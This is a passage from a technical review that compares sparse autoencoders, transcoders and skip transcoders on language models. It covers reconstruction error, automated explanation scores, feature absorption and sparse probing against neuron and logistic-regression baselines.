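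The loss figures suggest that much of the variance the Gemma SAE missed didn't matter for the model's predictions. It increased loss by 1.1% to 2.1%, depending on the layer, while the Llama SAEs, which missed far less variance, increased it by 1.5% to 2.0%.

One possible explanation involves tokens with unusually long output vectors. If one token in 1,000 has an output 100 times as long as the rest, it carries about 91% of the total squared length. A dictionary that reconstructs the other 999 perfectly but fails on that token will have an FVU of around 0.9. The other possible explanation involves the RMSNorm that Gemma 2 applies after each MLP layer. If the SAE worked on the vector before this normalisation, an output with the right direction but only a tenth of the right length would have an FVU of about 0.81, and the normalisation would restore the length almost completely. Either effect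 would make variance explained a poor measure of the SAE's quality, but neither has been shown to be the cause.

Training may also have gone wrong. Paulo and colleagues used no auxiliary loss, whereas the TopK recipe from Gao and colleagues includes one to revive dead latents. If many latents died, reconstruction error would rise in both designs, but it would rise less in the skip transcoder because its affine map doesn't depend on latents, which could produce a large gap between the two. One way to check would be to score a strong SAE trained by another group. Lieberum and colleagues had already released MLP-output SAEs for every layer of this model, but Paulo and colleagues give no figures for them.

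The loss figures also have a precision problem. By layer, the Gemma increases are 0.5%, 1.1%, 1.6% and 2.1%, all close to whole multiples of 0.53%, and the Llama increases are all multiples of 0.5%. This is probably due to rounding. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, values between 2 and 4 are spaced 1/64 apart, which is about half a percent of a loss near 3. If so, the headline increases of 1.60% and 0.53% are three rounding steps and one rounding step.

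Rounding can't reverse the order of two losses, so the skip transcoder increased loss less than the SAE at all four Gemma layers. The size of its advantage is less certain, because if the values were rounded only once, at the end, the true ratio could be as low as 1.5 instead of 3. On Llama, the two designs have identical reported loss increases at layers 2, 12 and 14, although the skip transcoder explains 5 to 7 points more of the variance there. Rounding could conceal a small difference in loss at those layers.

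So the Gemma result supports the direction of the claimed gain but is weak evidence of its size. The Pythia 160M figures are better evidence because they don't show this rounding, the SAE is reasonable, and the plain transcoder is included for comparison. On Pythia, the gain over the SAE after the first layer is between 2 and 12 points of variance, which is useful but much smaller than the 50 to 60 points on Gemma.

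### The skip path in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the skip connection. For their December 2025 release, they trained transcoders and CLTs for Gemma 3 with and without an affine skip. The versions with a skip had lower FVU at a given L0, for both single-layer transcoders and CLTs. This agrees with the Pythia 160M results and extends them to JumpReLU, gated layers and dictionaries that span several layers.

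They attribute the improvement partly to the parameters the skip connection adds, though these are few compared with those in a wide transcoder. They also attribute it partly to the skip connection handling linear computation that the latents would otherwise have to do.

The comparison does not include an SAE, so we can't tell from it whether a skip transcoder on Gemma 3 reconstructs the same output better than a good SAE. But the same release includes MLP-output SAEs for every layer, with the same widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 latents) and the same L0 targets (10 and 100). If the transcoders and SAEs reconstruct activations at the same point in the model, anyone could compare SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders without training any new dictionaries, and with a much stronger SAE than the one Paulo and colleagues used for Gemma 2.

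The comparison also covers only FVU. A lower FVU doesn't always bring the model's predictions closer to the original's, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found when they added a skip connection to a model built from its own most active neurons.

### Matched comparisons in 2026

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) makes the most careful comparison of plain transcoders with SAEs. It studies FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in several steps. The model's early layers process text and image tokens in separate streams, each with its own MLP layers. The team picked an early, a middle and a late layer, and for each stream trained three transcoders and three SAEs at different sparsity levels. All the dictionaries had the same architecture and training setup. The only difference between the two types was that the SAEs took the MLP output as their input,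 while the transcoders took the MLP input.

At matched L0, the transcoders did about as well as the SAEs or modestly better in all six settings. If anything, the setup favoured the SAEs, because both designs initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which suits an SAE better than a transcoder.

The error varied far more between streams than between designs. In the image stream at layer 6, a transcoder with 138 active latents out of 49,152 left 28% of the variance unexplained. In the text stream at the same layer, the default transcoder left less than 1% unexplained. The text figures may understate the error for both designs, because the software pads every prompt to 512 tokens and most of the text data is therefore padding.

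Mazur and colleagues let each dictionary adjust its input according to the current denoising step. This adjustment does not increase L0, but without it the text-stream transcoder at layer 6 had about twice the error (0.0174 instead of 0.0088). If only the transcoders had used it, they would have looked much better than the SAEs for a reason unrelated to the choice between encoding the input and encoding the output. Mazur and colleagues avoided this by including the adjustment in both, whereas Paulo and colleagues gave the skip path only to transcoders.

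In *Sparse Transformer*, the other matched comparison from 2026, the plain transcoder clearly outperformed the SAE. On an MLP layer with eight active units per token, a transcoder with eight active latents reached a normalised error of 0.01, against 0.038 for the SAE. This fits the argument about rank, because the layer's local map has rank at most 8. Eight latents can match that, which leaves no dense linear part for a skip connection to handle.

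Apart from this artificial layer, plain transcoders matched or beat SAEs in the two comparisons that used ReLU with an L1 penalty, one on three language models and the other on FLUX. They did worse in the two that used newer activation functions, JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B and TopK on Pythia 160M. I would not draw strong conclusions from four comparisons that also differ in model, data and tuning.

 

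### What the skip map itself explains

The skip connection has lowered reconstruction error in every test so far, and on Pythia 160M it accounts for skip transcoders' entire lead over SAEs. But $W_{\text{skip}}$ is dense, and nobody has yet explained what it does in any of these models.

On Pythia 160M, the skip matrix has as many entries as the encoder and decoder vectors of 384 latents. The comparison at $k = 32$ is therefore between an SAE that uses 32 latents per token and a skip transcoder that uses 32 latents per token plus this matrix. The matrix's size somewhat overstates how much it adds to what must be explained, because it is the same for every token and would only need explaining once. It is also linear, so multiplying any input direction by $W_{\text{skip}}$ gives exactly what the skip path writes in response. This makes the matrix easier to study than the layer it helps to replace,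 although it isn't sparse.

The simplest control is an affine map alone. Ordinary linear regression on the layer's recorded inputs and outputs finds the matrix $A$ and vector $c$ that minimise $\|y - Ax - c\|_2^2$, and the map's FVU can then be reported. This takes very little compute next to training a dictionary. If such a map explained 60% of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, a model with no latents could achieve most of the skip transcoder's 67% to 82%, and comparing the skip transcoder with the SAE would largely mean comparing linear regression with the SAE. The latents would account for most of the explained variance if the map explained only 10%.

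The gain can't be divided into separate shares for the skip path and the latents, because their contributions overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the affine map alone explains 60%, a plain transcoder 50%, and the two together 75%. Adding the skip path to the latents then gains 25 points, while adding the latents to the map gains only 15. Calculating the overlap requires all three figures. Paulo and colleagues provide the plain and combined figures for Pythia 160M, but only the combined one for Gemma and Llama.

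Switching off the latents in a trained skip transcoder doesn't measure how linear the layer is, because the skip path was trained with latents that correct its output. The resulting error can be much higher than that of an affine map fitted by itself. For example, a skip transcoder can exactly reproduce the earlier layer that computes $|x_1|\,v$, with a skip path that writes $x_1 v$ and one latent that corrects it when $x_1$ is negative. Without the latent, the error is zero for positive $x_1$ and $2|x_1|$ for negative $x_1$. If $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, the mean squared error is 2 and the variance of $|x_1|$ is $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.36$, which gives an FVU of about 5.5. An affine map fitted by itself would have an FVU of 1, because $|x_1|$ has no linear relation to $x_1$ and the best the map can do is predict the mean.

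A second control would give the SAE a skip path too. It can't run from the SAE's own input, because that input is the target, and an identity matrix would copy it perfectly with no latents active. The path has to start from the MLP layer's input instead:

$$\hat{y} = W_D\,\sigma(W_E\,y + b_E) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_D.$$

The latents still encode the output $y$, as in any SAE, but they now have the help of a linear skip connection, as in a skip transcoder. This hybrid is unsuitable for tracing circuits because its encoder needs the output it is supposed to explain, but it is useful as a baseline. If it reconstructed better than a skip transcoder, as the SAE did compared with the plain transcoder on Pythia 160M, then the reported advantage would come from the skip connection rather than from transcoders.

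Paulo and colleagues named the comparison with an affine approximation as future work. Neither they nor McDougall and colleagues report that comparison or an SAE with a skip. The closest experiment is by Shabalin and Piotrowski, who found that a skip path also lowered the FVU of pruned neurons. This at least shows that a skip can improve the reconstruction of units other than transcoder latents.

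Practical tasks such as probing and steering use the latents, but anything that $W_{\text{skip}}$ carries reaches the output without passing through them. A skip transcoder can therefore have lower error than a plain one while its latents contain less of what the layer does. In the worked example with the halving layer, the skip transcoder reached zero error with a single latent, which had no information about three of the four coordinates. A concept that the layer only passes along or rescales could be missing from the latents in the same way, even as the FVU improves.

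## Whether transcoder latents are easier to explain

The case for transcoders also rests on explanation scores. To compute these scores, one language model writes a description of a latent and another uses it to predict where the latent fires.

### How the scores work

Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders and SAEs in 2025 using the scoring pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). They ran each model on 10 million tokens and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then gave an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the latent fired, with the active tokens highlighted. Four snippets came from each tenth of the latent's activation distribution, so the sample included weak activations as well as strong ones. The explainer wrote a short description of what the snippets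 had in common.

A scorer, again Llama 3.1 70B, gets this description and new snippets, but not the activations. In detection, it reads a plain snippet and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marks are on the active tokens if the latent fires in the snippet, and on arbitrary tokens if it doesn't. Both tests use 50 snippets where the latent fires and 50 where it doesn't, so guessing scores 50%.

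Simulation is a more demanding test, in which the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Paulo and colleagues computed it only on the 50 snippets where the latent fires, so the score is little evidence about false positives on other text.

The same description can score well on one test and badly on another. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "is" in certain sentences, which the explainer described as verbs linking a subject to additional information. That description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fits it, but only 0.43 on detection, because it doesn't specify which sentences count. The description of another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part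 of the address made the latent fire. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69, simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

### The human comparison of 2024

Before these automatic comparisons, Dunefsky and colleagues had judged latents by hand. They shuffled together 50 random latents from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia 410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's inputs. They then looked at the text that most activated each latent, without knowing which dictionary the latent came from, and decided whether they could see a pattern.

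| | Transcoder | SAE on MLP input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples this small, the difference of 6 percentage points in the top row has a standard error of about 8 points, so the result is consistent with no difference or with a fairly large one.

The SAE and the transcoder differed more clearly in the kind of latents they learned. Among the interpretable ones, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. This may be because an SAE on the layer's input has to reconstruct the identity of the current token even if the layer doesn't use it.

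### The 2025 scores

Paulo and colleagues found a much larger advantage for transcoders. Each cell below gives the scores for the SAE, the plain transcoder and the skip transcoder, in that order. Fuzzing and detection scores are percentages averaged over about 500 latents, and simulation scores are correlations for 50 latents.

| Model | k | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
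| Pythia 160M | 32 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 0.28 / 0.46 / 0.47 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.30 / – / 0.42 |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.35 / – / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 0.34 / – / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 0.35 / – / 0.44 |

The skip transcoder scores highest in every row, but most of its lead over the SAE remains without the skip path. On Pythia 160M at $k = 32$, the skip transcoder beats the SAE by 11.8 points on fuzzing, and the plain transcoder beats it by 10.8. For reconstruction, by contrast, the skip path accounted for the whole lead.

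The lead is smallest on Gemma, at about 4 points. Even this lead is probably too large to be explained by which latents were scored. In the 2024 study, fuzzing scores for the middle half of latents typically spanned about 19 points. If the spread here is similar, the difference between two averages over 500 latents has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Differences between training runs could add to this uncertainty, and Paulo and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The Gemma SAE had the highest fuzzing score of any SAE in the table despite its very poor reconstruction, so a dictionary can miss most of the variance and still have latents that are easy to describe.

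A latent's theme is often clear when it fires strongly but muddled when it fires weakly. When Paulo and colleagues split the test snippets by activation strength, the explanations became less accurate as activations weakened for every design, but accuracy fell more slowly for both kinds of transcoder. Explanations of transcoder latents also caused fewer false alarms on text where the latent did not fire.

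### What can raise a score

A high fuzzing score is weaker evidence of a good explanation than it appears, because counting marks can be enough to score well. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. The code behind these runs put more marks on snippets where the latent was silent (3.6 on average) than on those where it fired (1.9). A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number in silent snippets, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9% without using the description, compared with 83.8% for the language-model scorers. The current version of the 2024 pipeline has a similar flaw, because it always marks the same position in silent snippets.

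Chen found no sign that the two scorers in the stored runs used the number of marks, and did not show that any published ranking is wrong. Detection doesn't involve marks, and the skip transcoder's lead is nearly as large there as on fuzzing (on Pythia 160M, 10.7 points for detection and 11.8 for fuzzing). The flaw therefore can't account for most of the transcoders' advantage.

Scores also depend on the pipeline. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the description. Together, these choices changed the scores more than the SAE architecture did. Detection was the most stable score, while fuzzing was unreliable under every kind of variation. This is a good reason not to compare scores across papers, but it is less of a problem for Paulo and colleagues, who put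 all their dictionaries through the same pipeline.

High scores also don't prove that training has learned anything the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) offers an alternative test that doesn't need a written description of the latent. A judge sees four snippets where the latent fires and one where it doesn't, and has to pick out the one where it doesn't. People succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for individual latents correlated with theirs at 0.85. The test would suit a comparison of transcoders and SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose ran it only on MLP-output SAEs.

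### The objective or the input

Paulo and colleagues changed both where the encoder reads, from the MLP layer's output to its input, and the task, from reconstructing the vector it reads to predicting another one. All three scores depend only on where a latent fires, which the encoder determines. If patterns in the MLP input are easier to describe than patterns in the output, a transcoder would score higher even if its training objective made no difference.

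For this reason, Dunefsky and colleagues used an SAE on MLP inputs in their human test on Pythia 410M, and they found the transcoder and SAE nearly equal. The 2025 comparison included the same model, but there the skip transcoder beat an SAE on MLP outputs by 11 points on both fuzzing and detection. This contrast suggests that much of the lead may come from reading MLP inputs rather than outputs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the human test was small and used only the strongest activations, while part of the transcoders' advantage in 2025 was at weaker ones.

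There is also direct evidence that the site affects scores. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues compared two SAEs with the same number of latents on Llama 3.1 8B. The one on the residual stream had a median of 81% on fuzzing and 83% on detection, and the one on MLP outputs had 79% on both. These differences of 2 and 4 points are much smaller than the transcoders' lead on Pythia but similar to their lead on Gemma. However, the residual stream is not quite the same as the MLP input.

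The best evidence that the objective matters comes from *Sparse Transformer*, where the layer's true neurons are known and easy to explain. For each neuron, the closest transcoder decoder vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the direction the neuron writes, compared with 0.465 for the SAE (1 means the same direction). But this SAE also took the MLP output as its input, so the difference could again come from either the objective or the input.

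Separating the effect of the site from the effect of the training objective requires three dictionaries with the same width and $k$: an SAE on the MLP input, an SAE on the MLP output, and a transcoder. If the input SAE scored as well as the transcoder, the gain would come from the site. None of these studies scored all three.

The scores also don't measure what a latent writes, which matters more for transcoders because their latents can detect one thing and write another. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues measured how well descriptions predict the effect of intervening on a latent, using SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and found that these intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues report no intervention scores for transcoders.

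### Feature absorption

A description can also fail because the latent doesn't fire on some inputs that fit it. Suppose one latent fires on words starting with L and another on the word "lion". Representing "lion" properly takes both, unless the "lion" latent also writes the direction for "starts with L". The first latent then doesn't need to fire on "lion", so fewer latents are active and reconstruction is no worse. It still fires on other L-words, except perhaps common ones that have their own latents. This is called feature absorption, and *A is for Absorption* (2024) found it to be more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

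Researchers measure absorption by finding the latents that best predict a word's first letter, then counting how often those latents fail to activate on a word while a more specific latent represents the letter instead. Paulo and colleagues measured it in three models, and the results vary widely from layer to layer. At layer 0 of Llama 3.2 1B, the absorption score was 80.7 for the SAE and 4.7 for the skip transcoder (lower is better). At layer 14, it was 0.1 for the SAE and 52.0 for the skip transcoder.

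| Model | Layers tested | SAE average | Skip transcoder average | Layers where the SAE did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 32.0 | 40.8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 1 |

The averages don't support the idea that skip transcoders reduce absorption. The small differences in the SAE's favour also mean little, because many of the individual scores have an uncertainty of 15 to 25 points. Paulo and colleagues didn't expect an improvement, since predicting a different target doesn't remove the incentive to use fewer latents.

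Explanation scores easily miss such gaps because the non-activating snippets are random text that rarely contains the concept. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* describes a latent for the word "search" and its variants that has perfect detection and fuzzing scores. Yet the latent doesn't fire on several instances of "search" in the same text that activates it.

### Binary latents

That latent comes from a binary skip transcoder, in which every active latent has the value 1. This is meant to remove weak activations, which are the hardest to explain. On the small model SmolLM2-135M, it raised the average explanation score but also made the loss increase larger. It also produced some latents that fire extremely often and have no clear meaning, including one active on more than half of all tokens. The binary version lost its advantage when the averages gave more weight to latents that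 fire more often. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B it kept that advantage, though in a single training run.

Paulo and colleagues report only unweighted averages, so the same weighting could change the comparison between transcoders and SAEs. It wouldn't necessarily make the transcoders look worse, since they had fewer very frequent latents than the SAEs.

### Replacing latents with their explanations

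If the descriptions captured what the latents do, they could replace the latents inside the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M and generated a description of each latent. They then prompted Llama 3 8B with each description and a passage of text to rate from 0 to 9 how strongly the latent should fire on the last token. They rescaled the ratings to match each latent's usual distribution of activations, kept the 32 largest, passed them through the transcoder's decoder and put the result back into Pythia. This took about 327 million predictions for 10,000 passages.

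Using the transcoder with its real activations already raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. With all activations predicted from descriptions, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on only 10–15% of the data, about the same loss as when the MLP layer's output is set to zero. Without the rescaling, the loss was much higher.

The descriptions failed despite decent scores because the usual tests contain as many snippets where the latent is active as snippets where it is silent, while in real text nearly every latent is silent. A description that correctly identifies 80% of active cases and 80% of silent ones scores 80% on detection, about the same as the skip transcoders on Pythia 160M. But on a real token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are silent, so descriptions of this quality would correctly mark about 26 latents as active and wrongly mark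 some 6,500 others. Paulo and Belrose did find that the descriptions correctly identified only about 80% of silent cases. Even at 99%, there would be ten false positives for every active latent, and it would take 99.9% to reduce that to one. Rescaling removed many of the false positives, but it also switched off latents that should have been active.

Descriptions with higher detection scores still had fewer false alarms and missed fewer real activations, and replacing the best-scoring latents did less damage than replacing random ones. A stronger model than Llama 3 8B might also make better predictions from the same descriptions. But a lead of about 4 to 15 points on a balanced test is small compared with the precision that replacement requires. Paulo and Belrose got similar results with an SAE on the residual stream but did not test one on the MLP output, so the experiment doesn't show whether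 the transcoders' higher scores make their descriptions better replacements.

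## Probing for known concepts

Probing tests whether a classifier can detect a known concept, such as "this text is in French", from a model's activations. A sparse probe can use only a few latents, so it works well only if some latents in the dictionary correspond to the concept. Explanation scores instead start with a latent and measure how well a description fits it.

### How a sparse probe works

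Kantamneni and colleagues run the language model on texts with the label 1 (concept present) or 0 (concept absent), take the activation vector at each text's last token, and pass it through the SAE's encoder. This gives every latent an activation on every text. They then score each latent $i$ by the difference between its class means on the training texts,

$$s_i = |m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}|,$$

where $m_i^{+}$ is the latent's average activation on texts with label 1 and $m_i^{-}$ its average on texts with label 0. They keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences, fit a logistic regression on those $k$ numbers, and test it on new texts. The steps for a transcoder are the same, except that its encoder reads the MLP layer's input. Here $k$ is the number of latents in the probe, not the number active per token.

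SAEBench uses probes with one, two or five latents and reports accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly use 16 or 128 latents and report AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive text above a random negative one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The way latents are ranked affects the probe's score. Suppose latent A fires at strength 1 on every positive text, latent B fires at strength 20 on one positive text in ten, and neither fires on negative texts. Ranking by difference in means selects B for a one-latent probe, because its difference is 2 and A's is 1. The probe's AUC is then only 0.55, because B is inactive on the other nine-tenths of the positive texts as well as on the negative ones. A probe using A would have an AUC of 1. Rarely active latents can therefore score badly even if they never fire on negative texts.

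Karvonen and colleagues treat sparse probing as a diagnostic rather than a practical task. Their SAEs scored within a narrow range regardless of design, width or sparsity. All of them clearly outperformed probes on the same number of raw residual-stream channels, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

### Why transcoders might do better or worse

Paulo and colleagues point out that training does not push a transcoder to represent a concept that its layer doesn't use, and they find it surprising that transcoders can compete with SAEs on probing at all. A skip transcoder's latents could miss more concepts, since $W_{\text{skip}}$ can carry those that the layer only passes on. Transcoders can also split a concept by its causes. In the earlier example of a layer that computes $|x_1|\,v$, an SAE has one latent for $v$, while a transcoder has two, one for each sign of $x_1$. If both signs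 are equally common, a probe for $v$ that uses a single transcoder latent misses half the cases and gets an AUC of 0.75.

An earlier layer may have already encoded that the text is French, and the current MLP may use that information without including it in its output. A transcoder can have a latent for it because its encoder reads the MLP's input, but an SAE trained on the MLP's output may not. Transcoders also recovered the true units more accurately than SAEs in *Sparse Transformer*, although this helps a probe only if those units match the concepts that people have labelled.

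As with explanation scores, a difference in probe scores could come from the encoders' inputs rather than from the dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues don't report ordinary logistic regressions on the full MLP input and the full MLP output, which would show how well the concept can be predicted from each.

### Skip transcoders against SAEs

Paulo and colleagues ran SAEBench's probing test on the dictionaries from their reconstruction comparison. These are the scores, in percent, at 16 layers of three models.

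| Model | Layer | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 71.5 | – | 70.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 80.0 | – | 76.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 78.9 | – | 75.2 |
| Pythia 160M | 0 | 71.9 | 66.1 | 69.3 |
| Pythia 160M | 2 | 59.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 4 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 65.9 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 8 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
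| Pythia 160M | 10 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 69.9 | – | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 69.5 | – | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 70.9 | – | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 68.7 | – | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 72.2 | – | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 74.9 | – | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 71.1 | – | 75.3 |

The skip transcoder trails the SAE at all three Gemma layers but leads at five of the six Pythia layers and four of the seven Llama layers. It leads by an average of 1 point over the 16 layers. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the two designs perform similarly, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. The claim of similar performance is fair, and the claim about later layers is true of Pythia. On Gemma, however, the skip transcoder falls further behind at layers 14 and 18 than at layer 10, and on Llama the SAE is ahead at layers 8 and 10.

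Many of these gaps could be noise. Chanin's audit of SAEBench found that with one latent per probe, a gap below about 3.5 points between single runs means little. Paulo and colleagues don't state how many latents their probes used, but if it was one, seven of the 16 gaps exceed that threshold. The skip transcoder scores higher in five of those seven, and the SAE scores higher in the other two, both on Gemma.

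Surprisingly, the SAEs on Gemma gave better probes than the skip transcoders, even though they reconstructed the MLP output far worse at these layers. One possible reason is that much of the output the skip transcoder reconstructs goes through $W_{\text{skip}}$, which isn't part of the probe's input. The Pythia results don't support this explanation. The skip transcoder averages 70.0 there and the plain transcoder 68.1, so adding the skip path doesn't seem to have removed any labelled concepts from the latents.

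The probing scores are closer when the transcoder is compared with a better SAE on the same Gemma model. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran SAEBench on the SAEs and plain transcoders that Lieberum and colleagues had released for Gemma 2 2B. At layer 13, with about 16,000 latents in each dictionary, the transcoder scored 0.854 on probing and the SAE 0.846, a difference too small to favour either design. This SAE explained 70% of the variance and the transcoder 64%.

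### Ordinary probes as the baseline

Detecting a concept doesn't require a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs add anything to standard methods on 113 yes/no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. The baselines were logistic regression on the full activation vector and four other common classifiers.

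For each task, the researchers picked the method with the best score on validation data and measured its score on separate test data. They did this once choosing among only the baselines and once with SAE probes added, so the difference shows how much a practitioner would gain from having SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

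Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes in conditions that make a dense probe hard to learn, where SAEs should have had a better chance. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, such as in another language.

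SAE probes won more often when they used all of a text's tokens instead of only the last one, but much of this gain came from comparing them with baselines that used only the last token. Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text raised the SAE probe's win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline probe that also used all the tokens, learning one direction for weighting them and another for scoring them, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

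One latent did help find labelling errors in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It often fired on ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical". A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On those examples, a classifier built on this latent beat logistic regression by a wide margin, even though both had learned from the faulty labels. Their accuracy over all the examples was about the same, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. Logistic regression could also find the mislabelled sentences.

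These experiments used residual-stream SAEs, so they don't directly test transcoders. They do show that matching an SAE on probing, as transcoders roughly do, is a low standard.

### Single neurons as the baseline

A transcoder can be compared more directly with the MLP layer's own neurons. Ye and colleagues treated each layer as a ready-made dictionary, with the neurons' activations as latents and their output weights as decoder vectors. They ran SAEBench on this dictionary in five models, from Pythia 70M to Gemma 2 9B, and compared it with released SAEs and, where available, transcoders. They also tested neurons with random weights and a version of the dictionary that keeps only the ten most active neurons per token. Separately, they rated latents by hand and matched transcoder latents to neurons.

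| Probing score | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transcoder | 0.854 | – |
| SAE on MLP output | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Ye and colleagues report error ranges of up to ±0.17, but these mostly reflect how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The comparison with random neurons is more informative, as they come within 0.06 of the transcoder and beat the ten most active trained neurons. Ye and colleagues suggest that probes can pick up unintended signals in the datasets. A random layer still passes on information about which words a text contains, which may be enough for many of the tasks.

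Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger comparison in October 2026, using the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues and nine pairings of a transcoder with its model's neurons. They counted each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, because different inputs produce each sign. In the table below, one side wins a task if its AUC with one unit is more than 0.005 above the other's. The last two rows show skip transcoders.

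| Model | One unit: neurons / transcoder | 16 units: neurons / transcoder | Tasks won: neurons / transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 0.883 / 0.843 | 0.925 / 0.911 | 79 / 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,000 latents | 0.883 / 0.839 | 0.925 / 0.910 | 80 / 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 / 0.849 | 0.919 / 0.907 | 70 / 18 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 / 0.829 | 0.921 / 0.900 | 83 / 13 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 / 0.819 | 0.909 / 0.890 | 79 / 15 |
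| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 / 0.785 | 0.886 / 0.859 | 80 / 15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 / 0.811 | 0.902 / 0.879 | 82 / 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, skip | 0.872 / 0.802 | 0.913 / 0.882 | 87 / 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, skip | 0.861 / 0.817 | 0.906 / 0.887 | 83 / 6 |

Neurons outperform transcoders in every pairing, even though the transcoders have more latents. The gap shrinks from 0.03–0.07 with one unit to 0.01–0.03 with 16.

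The absolute scores are somewhat too high because Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task by its test score. They did this for both sides, so it is unlikely to explain margins as wide as 87 tasks to 8. The Gemma 2 2B figure is also less certain because the release doesn't state which activation function its skip transcoder uses, and they assumed TopK. They checked the activation function for the Llama 3.2 1B skip transcoder, so that row is safer evidence.

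On Gemma 2 2B, this result conflicts with that of Ye and colleagues, who found that the transcoder beat the neurons by 0.027. The two studies used different transcoders, layers and tasks, but the choice of token may matter most. SAEBench pools activations over the whole text, so a latent that fires once anywhere can count. Shabalin and Piotrowski followed Kantamneni and colleagues in using only the last token, where most latents are inactive. A neuron usually has some activation there, and a unit that ranks every text, even roughly, tends to get a higher AUC. Part of the neurons' lead may therefore come from being less sparse rather than from representing the concepts better.

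### Two-word phrases

The tasks on which transcoders did beat neurons were consistently about recognising pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski investigated this further using 1,500 common phrases such as "social security" and "public health". For each phrase, they collected 1,600 texts that end in the phrase, 800 that end in its second word without the first, and 800 where a different word follows the first. They then probed layers 0 to 5.

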